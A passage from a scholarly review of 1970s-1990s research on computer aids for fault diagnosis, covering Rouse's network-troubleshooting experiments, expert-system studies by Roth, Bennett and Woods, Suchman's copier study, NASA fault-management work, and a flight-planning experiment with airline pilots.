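All these proposals assumed that people would want roughly the same things from a program as from a human adviser. Jönsson and Dahlbäck (1988), in *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend*, questioned this assumption. They observed that most AI research on dialogue started from human conversation because researchers considered it the most natural form of communication, and then inferred that communication with a computer should resemble it as closely as possible. That inference doesn't follow, since people are happy to use cash machines, for example, without wanting to negotiate with them.

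Gilbert noted that explanation occurred throughout recorded conversations between people but was rare in records of people using computers. It was rare even in experiments by Rogers in which a person secretly typed the computer's replies.

Gilbert offered three possible reasons. Computers had a poor reputation for explaining themselves, so users may not have asked for explanations because they didn't expect to get them. Talking to a computer is also a strange social situation, which may lead people to give commands. And most programs of the time couldn't give useful explanations. The last reason is less convincing for Rogers's experiment, where a hidden human gave the answers, but users who believed they were dealing with a machine could still have had low expectations. If so, they might start to ask more once they had used a program that answered well.

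Hartley and colleagues collected think-aloud protocols by asking people to voice their thoughts and questions while using the UNIX mail program. According to Wasson and Akselsen, people asked what the program could do, whether a planned first step was right, why a command had failed and what to do next. These questions are much like those people ask human advisers, so computer users may want similar help even when they don't type a request for it. However, telling people to voice questions probably leads them to come up with more than they otherwise would.

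Even if users wanted to negotiate, a program of the 1980s would have struggled to take part. The doctor who asked what the patient meant by diarrhoea could understand a hesitant, rambling answer. Finin and colleagues thought it would be foolish to have a program ask users what they meant by "often" or "concerning" and expect a usable reply. They were unsure whether the program should adopt the user's vocabulary or the user should adopt the program's, because each option required abilities that programs mostly lacked. Gilbert added that human advisers can start by assuming a stranger knows what anyone would know, and correct that assumption as they go. A program had very little information about its user.

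A more basic weakness is that the studies described advice without measuring its effects. A caller who negotiates an answer may be more satisfied with it, and more likely to follow it, without having received better advice. Carroll and his colleagues wrote in 1987 that nobody had systematically studied how well the different styles of advising worked. To separate the effect of shared control from that of the user's experience, researchers would have had to give people of similar experience the same problems, vary who led the session, and count how many problems they solved.

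## Laboratory experiments on computer-aided fault finding

In the late 1970s William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, had already begun roughly similar experiments. He gave people the same sorts of fault to find and counted their tests and mistakes, but he varied whether they had a computer aid rather than who led the session. The programme ran from 1976 to 1982 and, according to Georgia Institute of Technology's *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (1982), produced ten experiments and four models of how people find faults.

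The US Army helped to pay for the work because its mechanics were replacing many working parts. Knerr, Simutis and Johnson (1979), in *Computer-Based Simulations for Maintenance Training*, gave a year's figures for selected parts of one type of armoured vehicle. Of the parts that mechanics sent in as defective, 42 percent worked. Testing a working part took the repair shop an average of 1.5 hours, only 0.8 hours less than repairing a faulty one. Knerr and colleagues cautioned that the sample was not random and that poor training was only one possible cause. The pump technician made the same kind of mistake when she replaced a working cut-out.

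### The network task and its aid

Rouse's basic task, TASK, did not represent any real machine. The screen showed a grid of up to 49 numbered components, connected at random in a new pattern for each problem. A working component output 1 if all its inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise. One component was faulty and always output 0. Participants could see the final outputs at the right of the screen and test any connection to learn whether it carried a 1 or a 0. They kept testing until they could name the faulty component.

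A test result of 0 means that the fault is in the tested component or upstream of it. A 1 means that the component and everything upstream of it are working, because a fault in any of them would have made the output 0. In a sample problem that Knerr and colleagues describe, three components had a final output of 1 before the participant tested anything, so those three and the four that fed them were working. The participant needed six tests to find the fault, and the fourth was the first to show a 0.

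The aid made these deductions automatically and put an X through every component that could not be at fault. The participant still chose each test and so remained in control.

A simpler layout makes it easier to see how much such an aid can add. Suppose eight components are connected in a chain. The input is correct, the output is wrong, and each component is equally likely to be the faulty one. The technician can first test the output of the fourth component. If it is good, the fault is in components 5 to 8, and if it is bad, the fault is in components 1 to 4. A second test halves the remaining candidates to two, and a third identifies the faulty one, so halving always takes three tests.

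She could instead check the outputs in order, starting with the first component. A fault in component 1 takes one test to find, a fault in component 2 takes two, and so on up to seven. A fault in component 8 also takes seven, because a good seventh output leaves only the eighth component. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) ÷ 8, or 4.375 tests. The difference grows quickly as the chain gets longer. With 49 components, halving takes at most 6 tests, while checking in order takes about 25 on average.

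Suppose a participant is looking for the one faulty component in a row of eight. If she tests the fourth output and finds it good, the aid crosses out components 1 to 4, so she can see the four remaining candidates and where their middle is. But if she checks the components in order, the aid crosses out only one at a time, and she still needs 4.375 tests on average. The aid records the results and works out which components they rule out, but she has to decide which output to test next. She hardly needs this help with eight components in a row. In a grid of 49 with crossing connections, tracing everything upstream of a good output is laborious, and it is easy to forget what an earlier test has ruled out.

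### Fewer tests and fewer mistakes

Knerr and colleagues summarised the first five experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Problems | Effect of earlier practice with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineering students | Networks of 9, 25 or 49 components, at their own pace | Apparently better unaided work |
| 2 | Engineering students | Networks of 49 components, with 30, 60 or 90 seconds for each | None on unaided work |
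| 3 | 40 fourth-semester aircraft maintenance trainees | As in experiment 1 | Better unaided work |
| 4 | 48 first-semester aviation mechanic trainees | Simple networks, then more complex ones | None on the simple networks, mixed on the complex ones |
| 5 | Fourth-semester aircraft maintenance trainees | Networks, then three items of simulated equipment | Cheaper repairs on the simulated equipment |

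When people worked at their own pace without the aid, they used more tests than the best strategy required, and the excess grew with the size of the network. The aid reduced the number of tests. Rouse reported in 1978 that it also substantially reduced the number of mistaken diagnoses by doing the bookkeeping. In their summary, Knerr and colleagues gave the direction of these effects but not their size.

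They also concluded that people had difficulty using outputs of 1 efficiently, which showed that parts were working, and that the aid helped them do so. This fits the task, in which a 0 shows people where to look next but a 1 is useful only if they trace the connections backwards and remember which parts it has ruled out. *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding*, a US Army review from the late 1980s, described the neglect of negative evidence as a well-documented tendency in human problem solving. This tendency may also be related to the Army's pile of working parts, though a mechanic under orders to get a vehicle moving might swap a part without having misread any evidence.

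Time pressure changed how people worked. Most participants could solve a 49-component problem in 90 seconds, but doing so in 30 was very difficult. Rouse found that a fixed time limit seemed to push people towards "brute force" strategies. Knerr and colleagues thought people in a hurry used less of the available information and spent less time studying the aid.

### Working without the aid afterwards

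Some of Rouse's participants seem to have gained skill from working with the computer aid, although Bainbridge and Woods had feared that people who relied on a machine would lose the skill to work without it.

In the first experiment, half the students worked with the aid and then without it, and the other half did the reverse. The group that started with the aid needed fewer tests at first. After the switch there was no such difference, although only the other group now had the aid. Knerr and colleagues inferred that practising with the aid had improved the first group's unaided work, but both groups may simply have had enough practice by then that the aid no longer mattered. The third experiment is better evidence because it looked only at the move from aided to unaided work. Maintenance trainees who had practised with the aid did better after it was removed than those who had practised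 without it.

The fourth experiment was less encouraging. First-semester trainees also did better while they had the aid, but showed no benefit when they returned to the same kind of network without it. They then moved on to networks with feedback loops and a second type of component, which needed only one input of 1. Those who had used the aid started out worse than the others but eventually solved the problems faster, though not in fewer tests. Knerr and colleagues could not explain this pattern. They suggested that the beginners had used the aid to make the task easier, without trying to understand how it helped. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two groups from separate experiments, who may have differed in other ways.

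The students with a time limit showed no lasting benefit either. This matters for repair work, where somebody is usually waiting for the machine. A technician who consults an aid only when a stopped pump is holding up production may get the pump running sooner but learn very little.

Rouse's group also wanted to know whether practice on abstract networks would help people troubleshoot equipment, so they built a second simulation, FAULT (Framework for Aiding the Understanding of Logical Troubleshooting). Participants received a paper diagram of a system, such as a turboprop engine, and a symptom, such as an engine that turns over but will not start. They could read gauges, check connections between parts, remove a part for a bench test or replace it. Each action had a price, and the goal was to repair the system as cheaply as possible. In one sample problem, gauge readings were free, checking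 a connection cost $1, a bench test cost $27 and a new tachometer generator cost $199.

Trainees who had practised on the networks with the aid repaired the simulated equipment at lower total cost than those who had practised without it. They ordered fewer bench tests and used the free gauge readings more. In *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks*, Hunt (1981) used both simulations in a ten-week experiment. His 34 participants solved 5,440 problems, an average of 160 each.

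Hunt also built a model that explains why abstract practice might carry over. It had one set of rules for recognising familiar patterns of symptoms and another for tracing a fault through the structure of the system. The model's action matched the participant's half the time, and its rule matched about 70 percent of the time. Since the connections in TASK changed with every problem, participants had no symptoms to learn and could only practise tracing, which technicians have to rely on when symptoms are unfamiliar. The rules in an expert system such as MYCIN mostly link symptoms to causes, so they correspond to the model's rules for recognising symptoms.

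### Faults outside the operator's experience

Wan Chul Yoon and John Hammer, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built an aid for diagnosing novel faults. In *Aiding the operator during novel fault diagnosis*, Yoon and Hammer (1988) defined a novel fault as one that the operator has not met in either real operation or training. Remembered cases are of little use for such faults, so the operator has to reason about cause and effect. The aid contained a qualitative model of each component, which represented its behavior without exact numbers. The operator could also use the model to see how the system would behave if a suspected fault were real.

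*Deep-reasoning fault diagnosis* (1988) compared four kinds of information that such an aid can provide. To see how they differ, suppose the technician working on the pump has an aid of this type, with a model that covers the motor's cooling and a temperature gauge on the casing.

- Normal behaviour (N): the motor should warm up for a few minutes and then stay at a steady temperature.
- Observed behaviour (O): her separate readings, put together, show a motor that draws normal current and keeps getting hotter until it stops.
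- Observed against normal (O-N): the temperature is still rising when it should be steady.
- Observed against a hypothesis (O-HN): a faulty cut-out would stop a cool motor, but this motor is hot.

Diagnostic performance improved by almost a factor of two with the second and third kinds, O and O-N. Yoon and Hammer did not report a comparable gain for the other two. Operators may have learned little from predictions of normal behaviour that they didn't already know from training. Comparing observations with a hypothesis helps only someone who has a hypothesis worth testing, and forming one may be the hardest part of diagnosing a novel fault. Both explanations are guesses, but the result suggests that the operators' main difficulty was working out what the system was doing.

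None of these displays would mention boxes. However, a motor that overheats on normal current isn't losing heat as it should, which gives the technician a reason to check the air intake that the earlier program never provided. The new aid needs only a model of cooling to do this, although it would have a similar gap if its builder had left cooling out.

Later work by Yoon tested an even simpler aid. In a running plant, an operator's own actions can hide the evidence of a fault. If she closes the valves around a leaking pipe, for example, the leak no longer shows. Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997) call this symptom masking in *A Symptom-Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*. They report that Yoon and Hammer's operators had trouble returning to a state where the fault was visible, because reversing their actions seldom restored that state. Kim and colleagues therefore gave people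 a chronological list containing only what they had already done and observed, with a way to mark important moments.

Twelve undergraduates used a simulation of the system that supplies back-up water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. After several hours of training, each tried to diagnose five novel faults. The six students with the list took an average of 424 seconds per fault, compared with 815 for the six without it, and made about 12 checks instead of 35. They were no quicker to notice that something was wrong, but afterwards the unaided students repeated tests, gradually turned to less useful tests and lost track of earlier symptoms. With only six people in each group, one or two unusually good or bad students could have affected the size of the gap, but the aid reduced diagnosis time on all five faults. Much of the difficulty for these students was remembering what they had already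 found.

### Supporting the search or supplying the answer

These aids left the search to the person, but there was also experimental support for programs that do the search themselves and name the fault. *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding* describes a 1971 study by Elliott and Joyce in which high-school students with 12 hours of training followed a detailed step-by-step troubleshooting guide and did as well as or better than experienced Air Force technicians using conventional methods. If that result held in the field, an army could save most of the cost of teaching people to reason about faults.

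Experience in the US Navy suggested that it did not hold. According to the same review, a 1985 study by Nauta found that step-by-step training and aids had left technicians unprepared for many of the faults they met. Some could only swap parts until the problem went away, and lacked the basic knowledge to learn from what happened. The review reconciled the two findings by noting that procedures help beginners when the procedures are available and accurate. In practice, manuals arrived late, contained mistakes, and could cover only the faults that engineers had expected.

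Richardson and colleagues (1985), in *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, reported that automatic test equipment had high rates of false alarms and unnecessary removals of parts, and ran long, inflexible sequences of tests. They argued that automated diagnosis would be cheaper and more effective if it drew on human problem solving, and recommended research on how people and machines could diagnose faults together.

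According to the Army review, Yoon objected to programs that direct the session because of their effect on the person's thinking as well as on who has control. A program that asks its questions one at a time interrupts the person's own reasoning, which does the most damage when the fault is novel and the program is likely to fail. Yoon preferred an aid that made suggestions, or one that worked on a separate diagnosis while the person pursued their own.

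Another response was to improve the program. *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (1988) acknowledged that existing diagnostic systems could not handle novel faults and proposed one that would fall back on more general hypotheses when its specific knowledge ran out. Such a program might report that the motor's cooling had failed without identifying how, which would be useful to the pump technician. The two approaches therefore overlap, since a vague diagnosis leaves some of the search to the user, and an aid that rules out all but one component has in effect supplied the answer.

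There was also some evidence that keeping people active helps them. Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, had 112 people run a simulated industrial process in pairs. They told some to learn how the system behaved so that they could prevent problems and improve its efficiency, and told others that an alarm would sound when something needed adjusting. The active participants were better at monitoring the process and diagnosing a failure. Encouraging partners to talk tended to help active pairs and harm passive ones. The experiment varied the instructions rather than the diagnostic program, so it supports aids like Rouse's only indirectly.

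A direct comparison would have given one group an aid that tracked the candidates and another group a program that named the fault. Both groups would have worked on the same faults, including some that neither program's builders had foreseen. Rouse compared his aid with no aid, and Yoon and Hammer compared several kinds of support. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, Salvador and Sundstrom studied people who had to accept or reject a program's diagnosis of a network fault, but they examined how the program's stated confidence affected the decision. They remarked that surprisingly few studies had examined how people deal with such programs.

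### Simple tasks and an aid that was never wrong

The main strength of Rouse's method was that he could compare a person's choices with an exact standard, because the best possible series of tests can be worked out for any network in TASK. Every participant faced the same type of problem, and because the connections were random, nobody could succeed by remembering an earlier one. In ordinary repair work, observers rarely know how many tests a job should have taken, and no two technicians get the same fault under the same conditions.

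The experiments achieved control by leaving out many of the conditions of real repair work. TASK had one fault, a complete and accurate diagram, and tests that always gave the true result. FAULT added gauges and prices, but participants still worked from a diagram and a screen, without tools, noise or inaccessible parts. Many of the participants were students, and even the maintenance trainees had nothing to lose by a wrong answer. In 1979 Knerr and colleagues still listed transfer to actual equipment as a question for future research. Roth, Bennett and Woods later observed technicians repairing actual equipment under the direction of an expert system.

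Rouse's experiments did not test how people handle wrong advice, which is their most serious omission for the argument about joint cognitive systems. The aid's deductions followed with certainty from the rules of the network, so they were never wrong. The results therefore cannot help to estimate *r*, the share of wrong advice that people reject, in the formula for joint accuracy.

An aid of this type can give a wrong diagnosis outside the laboratory even if its logic is perfect. Suppose the second component in the chain of eight is faulty, and the technician tests the fourth output with a meter that wrongly shows a good signal. The aid crosses out components 1 to 4, including the faulty one. She tests the sixth output, which is bad, and the aid crosses out 7 and 8. The fifth is also bad, so the aid crosses out 6. Only component 5 is left, and it works. The screen looks the same as it would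 after a correct diagnosis, and to find the mistake she would have to doubt a reading that the aid has already used to rule out half the chain. Experiments in which the computer's advice is sometimes wrong can test whether people notice such errors.

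## Observations of technicians and operators using expert systems

Two years after Woods described his hypothetical machine consultant, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied a real one in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*. They watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in an electro-mechanical device, and looked for the points at which a session left the path the program's designers had expected. Rouse could compare the number of tests a person made with the best possible number, but Roth and colleagues gave up that precision to see what happened when people had to interpret the program's questions, handle the equipment and type in the results.

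Woods and other colleagues summarised the study in *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report on how people contribute to accidents in complex systems. The program followed the consultation model, which they called a "prosthesis", presumably because the machine replaces the user's own reasoning.

Sessions with the expert system broke down easily when technicians faced new situations or special conditions, made mistakes in following the instructions, or ran into bugs in the program. To get a session back on course, they had to know a good deal about the device, though the designers had assumed they would not need this knowledge.

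### How a session goes off course

A small mistake is enough to misdirect the diagnosis. In the pump example, the program prompts the technician to enter whether the motor current is within its rated range, but doesn't specify where to put the meter. A clip-on meter has to go around a single wire. Suppose she clips it around the whole supply cable, where the currents in the separate wires cancel out, and gets a reading of almost zero. She enters "no". The main rule for a faulty cut-out requires a normal current, so the program drops that rule and moves on to faults that would cut off the motor's power, starting with questions about fuses and loose connections.

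Those questions make sense for a motor that draws no current, but hers runs for ten minutes at a time, so it must be drawing current. To get the session back on track, she has to notice the contradiction, suspect the reading rather than the motor, and know how a clip-on meter works. The engineers who tested the program knew where to put the meter, so they may never have seen this problem.

A slip at the keyboard can cause the same problem. If she enters "fails to start" when she means "stops after starting", the program will reason correctly from that entry and diagnose a fault her pump doesn't have. The WHY command might help her notice the slip, because it lists the conditions already established, including the wrong one. It is less likely to expose the bad meter reading, because the list would show that the current is outside its rated range, which she already believes.

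Special conditions are harder still, because the technician may answer every question correctly. Suppose an electrician connected the pump to a temporary generator that morning, and the low voltage is making the motor run hot. The program has no question about the generator, just as it had none about the boxes, so the technician has to know about the generator and realise that it matters.

These accidents also affect the earlier calculation of joint accuracy. In that formula, *p*, the share of cases the machine gets right, was a fixed property of the machine, so a technician who accepted everything did exactly as well as the program alone. In a real consultation, *p* also depends on the technician, because she supplies the data. Suppose the program would diagnose 90 percent of faults correctly from perfect answers, a session needs ten answers, and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong.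 The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If any wrong answer ruins the diagnosis, the program's accuracy falls from 0.90 to about 0.74. If she catches and corrects half of her wrong answers, accuracy rises to about 0.81.

The figures are invented, and they rest on too harsh an assumption, because a wrong answer from the technician does not always lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the technician got the age of the cut-out wrong, for example, the program's figure for that part would drop from 0.75 to 0.64, but the cut-out would still head the list. Still, a program that does well with data entered by its builders may do noticeably worse with data entered by customers, so a technician who follows its advice completely may not match the advertised accuracy.

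### Whether clearer instructions would help

The obvious repair is to add "clip the meter around one wire only" to the question, but *Behind Human Error* argues that more careful wording removes only some problems. Organisations rarely have the resources to find and fix every ambiguity. The long, literal statements needed for exceptional situations also make instructions harder to follow in ordinary ones. A technician who has used a clip-on meter every day for ten years would have to read past this warning every time, along with similar ones for every other tool.

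Instructions that are clear individually may still be hard to combine. In one aviation incident the report mentions, the crew used about 26 different procedures. Using them required working out which applied, in what order, and whether one undid the effect of another.

People can follow each other's vague instructions because they work out what the speaker wants to achieve. If a foreman tells an apprentice to check the current, the apprentice can ask which wire to use, or the foreman can see that the meter is in the wrong place and correct it. The pump program receives only the typed answer, so it cannot detect the mistake.

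A better remedy may be to explain what each step is for. *Behind Human Error* describes a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembled an electrical circuit from instructions. People given only the steps made more mistakes in carrying them out than those whose instructions also related the steps to the structure and function of the device. If the pump program explained that the electrical current reading was meant to show whether the motor was working too hard, a reading near zero would immediately look odd to the technician.

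This kind of explanation differs from MYCIN's. A MYCIN-style WHY would show the technician which rule needs the motor current, but not what a plausible current would be or how to get a true reading. However, Smith and Goodman's result comes from assembly, where every step is known in advance. In diagnosis, the purpose of a test changes as the suspected faults change, so the system would have to generate a new explanation for each session.

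### Passive and active technicians

Some of the technicians passively carried out the program's instructions and typed in what they found. Others took a more active role, forming their own hypotheses about the fault and trying to steer the program towards them. Roth and colleagues found that the active technicians were more successful.

Steering a consultation program is awkward because the pump technician can influence the next question only through her answer to the current one. If she suspects the bearing, she might type UNKNOWN whenever a question concerns the cut-out, so that the program drops those rules and gets to the bearing sooner. To do this, she needs a fair idea of how the program reasons as well as how the pump works. *Behind Human Error* points out that any problem solving the user does runs parallel to the program's, independently of the exchange between them. An active technician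 therefore has to work out her own diagnosis while managing the program, which helps her with neither task.

The extra work can help because a technician with a hypothesis knows what readings to expect. For example, a technician who thinks the motor is working normally but getting hot will expect a normal current, and will check the meter if it shows almost none. Without a hypothesis, the technician has nothing to compare the reading with and will accept any number.

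It is less clear that being active caused the better results, because nobody assigned the technicians to be active or passive. Those who knew the device well would have found it easier to form a hypothesis, and they might have repaired the device faster even without a program. Coombs and Alty's studies of computer advisers had the same weakness. Roth and colleagues also studied only one program for one device. Passive technicians might have been at less of a disadvantage with a program that asked better questions.

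Idaszak and Hulin avoided the first problem in their simulated industrial process by deciding which operators to make active. Their result makes it more plausible that activity itself helps, although their study did not include an expert system. They also suggested that passivity comes from training, observing that passive monitoring is common when operators learn their work as a set of stimuli and responses, such as pressing a certain button when a certain light comes on. A passive technician may therefore be doing what she was taught, and a program that dictates one action after another would probably reinforce the habit.

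Active operators also make mistakes. Woods and colleagues had studied nuclear plant crews using paper instructions in simulated and actual accidents. *Behind Human Error* reports that the crews had two kinds of problem. Sometimes they kept following the instructions by rote after circumstances had changed. At other times they correctly recognised that the standard response wouldn't work, but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. Passive technicians are more likely to make the first kind of mistake, and active ones the second. Just telling technicians to use their own judgement may therefore replace one kind with the other, unless they also know the equipment well enough to judge.

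### Responsibility in practice

An operator can be blamed for either kind of mistake, which recalls Woods's responsibility-authority double bind. *Behind Human Error* describes three ways the user of an expert system can be wrong in hindsight. She can reject advice that turns out to be correct, follow advice that turns out to be inadequate, or rightly distrust the advice but fail to solve the problem herself. Reviewers know how the case ended, but she had to decide from uncertain data.

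The 1994 report describes the results on splitting authority from responsibility, including those of the study by Roth and colleagues, as "limited but consistent". Its most detailed example involves written procedures rather than a computer. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to develop comprehensive procedures. The managers of one plant required staff to follow the plant's procedures word for word. In 1993, Larry Hirschhorn published a study of what happened there.

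The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and new situations kept arising that they did not cover. Staff who followed the procedures exactly sometimes did the job badly. If they waited for formal permission to deviate, output suffered. If they deviated without permission and made a mistake, they could cause a safety problem or have to redo the work. Many of the staff were licensed professionals who could be fined personally for errors. Managers provided a way to change procedures, but it was slow and cumbersome. According to the report, this was unsurprising because granting changes freely would have undermined the policy of strict compliance.

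The plant's workers responded with a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". They quietly used their own judgement while appearing to comply. Woods had expected people in a double bind either to reject everything the machine offered or never to overrule it.

If technicians treated an expert system in the same way, its record would be misleading. Suppose the pump technician moves the boxes, finds that the pump works, and logs the repair as a new cut-out because that was the recommendation. Her manager sees another correct diagnosis, and the program's builders never learn that it has no rule about blocked air. This is only a possibility, since Hirschhorn studied one plant and its paper procedures, but it is a reason to be careful with success rates taken from repair logs.

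Charles Billings, who worked on aviation automation, used the double bind as a starting point for design. He argued that people who remain responsible for safe operation must keep effective authority over it. A program can meet this condition only if users can do something useful after rejecting its advice, and a formal right to press "no" doesn't guarantee that they can.

### First-time users of a copier

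Lucy Suchman studied people who, unlike repair technicians, knew little about the equipment and had never used the machine in front of them. She carried out the study at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and submitted it in 1984 as a doctoral dissertation in anthropology, according to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013). She published it as a PARC report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), and then as a book in 1987.

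The machine was a large, fairly complex photocopier with a computer-based "expert help system" to instruct its users. PARC had been working on the problem for some time. In February 1983 Richard Fikes gave a talk about one such program, Bluebonnet. *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* (Fikes, 1983) outlines how the program would get a description of the job from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the user through the steps. Fikes based it on an analysis of inexperienced users by Suchman and her colleague Austin Henderson. The designers had therefore started from evidence about real people's difficulties, but trouble still followed.

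The help system applied the consultation model to office work. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), the later edition of Suchman's book, classes it as an expert system.

To give the right instruction at the right time, the help system had to track what the user was doing. According to a summary of *Plans and Situated Actions*, the designers assumed that the user's purpose would provide enough context to interpret her actions. The system guessed her plan from the actions the copier could detect, then used that plan to interpret her later actions.

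Suchman videotaped pairs of people using the system for the first time. They talked to each other about what they thought was happening, so she didn't have to ask them to think aloud. She set out her transcripts in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions that it could, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reasons for displaying it. Each row shows how little of the users' activity reached the program.

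One of the two kinds of trouble that stood out was what Suchman called a false alarm, in which users thought something had gone wrong when everything was in order. Suppose two people want two-sided copies of a nine-page article in a bound journal. The program's plan is to have them copy each page onto a loose sheet, then put the sheets through an automatic feeder that can print on both sides. When the first sheet comes out with a blank back, one of them remarks that the machine has printed only one side, and they go back to change their description of the job. The copier can't detect the remark. It registers a new job and restarts the same plan, so another one-sided sheet comes out.

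Her other term was the garden path, where users make a mistake and miss the signs of it. Suppose the pair copy the first page and close the cover, expecting to be prompted for the second. The program treats a closed cover as a sign that they have finished copying the loose sheets, so it displays the next instruction, which they take as confirmation that they have done the right thing. They discover the mistake only when they pick up a two-sided copy of one page.

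A colleague standing beside them could have corrected either mistake in a few seconds. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman later explained that the system had "such a limited access to what people were actually doing" that it could not follow them merely by assuming they were carrying out a plan. The program used by the technician with the badly placed meter has the same limitation, because it receives the "no" she typed but no information about how she arrived at it.

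A page counter would have caught the second mistake if the program had also obtained the article's length, so an engineer might reply that the copier needed better sensors. Suchman argued more broadly that people use a plan as a resource, which they consult and adjust as circumstances change, and that the plan doesn't determine each action. A program could then have an exact description of what a user intended and still misinterpret what she did next. Duguid regards Suchman's book as a landmark among principled challenges to cognitive science and to "strong" AI. A designer can accept that this help system detected too little without taking a side in that dispute.

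The more important practical limitation is that Suchman did not compare the users on the tapes with people who had only printed instructions or an ordinary control panel, so her study can't show whether the help system did more good than harm. First-time users are a fair test of a help system because it is designed for them, but they are a poor guide to how someone works who uses the same diagnostic program every week and has learned whether a blank back or a question about fuses signals a problem.

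### Faults in machines that keep running

Spacecraft, aircraft and power stations keep running while operators deal with a fault, unlike a copier that pauses for its user or a factory pump that has already stopped. *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) evaluated programs that NASA was developing to help with this work, known as real-time fault management. The project brought together people from NASA's Johnson Space Center, the Mitre Corporation and two universities, including Woods, who was by then at Ohio State University.

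Nuclear plant accidents can be harder to diagnose when evidence develops over time. In one common type of reactor, a steam generator passes heat from the reactor's cooling water to a separate water system. If a tube inside the generator breaks, radioactive water leaks into that system and normally sets off radiation alarms. *Behind Human Error* considers a variant in which a loss of power just before the break stops the flow that carries radiation to the detectors. The crew sees only low water level and low pressure, which fit several kinds of leak. The remaining clue, an unusually high water level in one steam generator, takes time to appear. In both actual and simulated accidents, experienced crews took much longer to diagnose the version without the radiation signal.

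A question-and-answer program would have its own difficulties here. Its most reliable rule would probably start from the radiation alarm. The program would also tend to treat each answer the operator typed in as settled, although a water level that was normal at the start of the session might be high ten minutes later. Meanwhile, automatic controls may be compensating for the fault and hiding its effects. During the emergency, the operator would have to work out which of her earlier answers were out of date and go back to change them.

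Treating the effects of a fault may be more urgent than diagnosing it. *Behind Human Error* cites a 1992 study by Schwid and O'Donnell in which anaesthetists handled difficult simulated cases. About a third of them did too little to treat a serious fall in blood pressure because they concentrated on finding its cause. In a real case described in the same report, the doctors could not identify the source of a similar problem until it was over, but they recognised the kind of disturbance and treated its effects, and the patient survived. A program that keeps prompting for diagnostic data could draw attention away from treatment, even if it would eventually identify the fault correctly.

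Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992), in *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, concluded from the NASA work that designers should think of the user as one of several human and computer subsystems that share the task. The designer's first job is then to identify what these subsystems do and what information they need from one another to coordinate. They treated this as separate from designing displays and controls.

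For example, suppose a program on a spacecraft detects a weak pump in a cooling loop and switches to the backup. A display designer can decide whether the message should be red or yellow, but somebody must first decide whether the program reports the switch at all, how soon, and whether the flight controller can reverse it. If the program doesn't report the switch, she will see a steady temperature and may conclude that the first pump is healthy. She might then plan to rely on it later, a mistake that the choice of colour can't prevent.

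In the consultation model, the user serves the program's need for data. The NASA scheme treats the user as a subsystem, but it also requires the program to support the user, for example by keeping the controller informed about what it has done. The term "subsystem" can sound like a demotion, and Woods had complained in 1985 about designers who used people as an interface between the machine and its surroundings.

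The NASA work provides broader but less direct evidence than the other two studies. It covered several programs instead of one, so its conclusions don't depend on the faults of a single product. But its results, which Malin and colleagues presented as preliminary, were a description of fault management in aerospace, design recommendations with examples, open questions and advice on how to develop such systems. They did not show that controllers found faults sooner, or recovered from them more often, with a well-coordinated program than with a conventional one. The project is also not independent of the 1987 study, because Woods worked on both. Suchman's copier study gives his view of the consultation model more useful support, because she came from another discipline and watched people doing very different work.

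## Experiments in which the computer gives poor advice

NASA also helped pay for an experiment that made the kind of comparison its fault-management project lacked. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots worked on the same four weather problems, each using one of three versions of a planning program. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. In one of the problems, the computer's advice was poor, which was not the case in Rouse's experiments.

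En-route planning means rerouting an aircraft in flight, usually because of weather or traffic. The planner must balance safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort. Aircraft mostly follow "jet routes", which run between fixed navigation points, so there are many possible ways around a large storm.

### Three versions of a flight planner

All three versions showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. They also worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route on the screen. They differed in who proposed the route:

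- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route himself by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- In the request version, he could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original one. For this suggestion, the limits were no turbulence and no rain.

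Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked. In every version, the pilots could look at whatever they liked and made the final choice. Woods's main criticism of the consultation model, that the machine controlled the questions, therefore did not apply to this program. The experiment tested how a suggestion affected pilots who were free to ignore it.

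The table gives the number of pilots out of ten. "Explored both sides" means a pilot had specific routes on the screen for more than one way around the weather.

| Case | Pilots who | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored both sides | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Did not take the cheaper northern side | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Explored both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
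| 3 | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Explored both sides | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Took the northern side, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored both sides | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### What a suggestion changed

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of it, but most of those given a computer suggestion took a route that passed close to the storm as it turned back towards the destination. Six of the ten sketchers stayed farther north. A difference this large between the versions would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.004).

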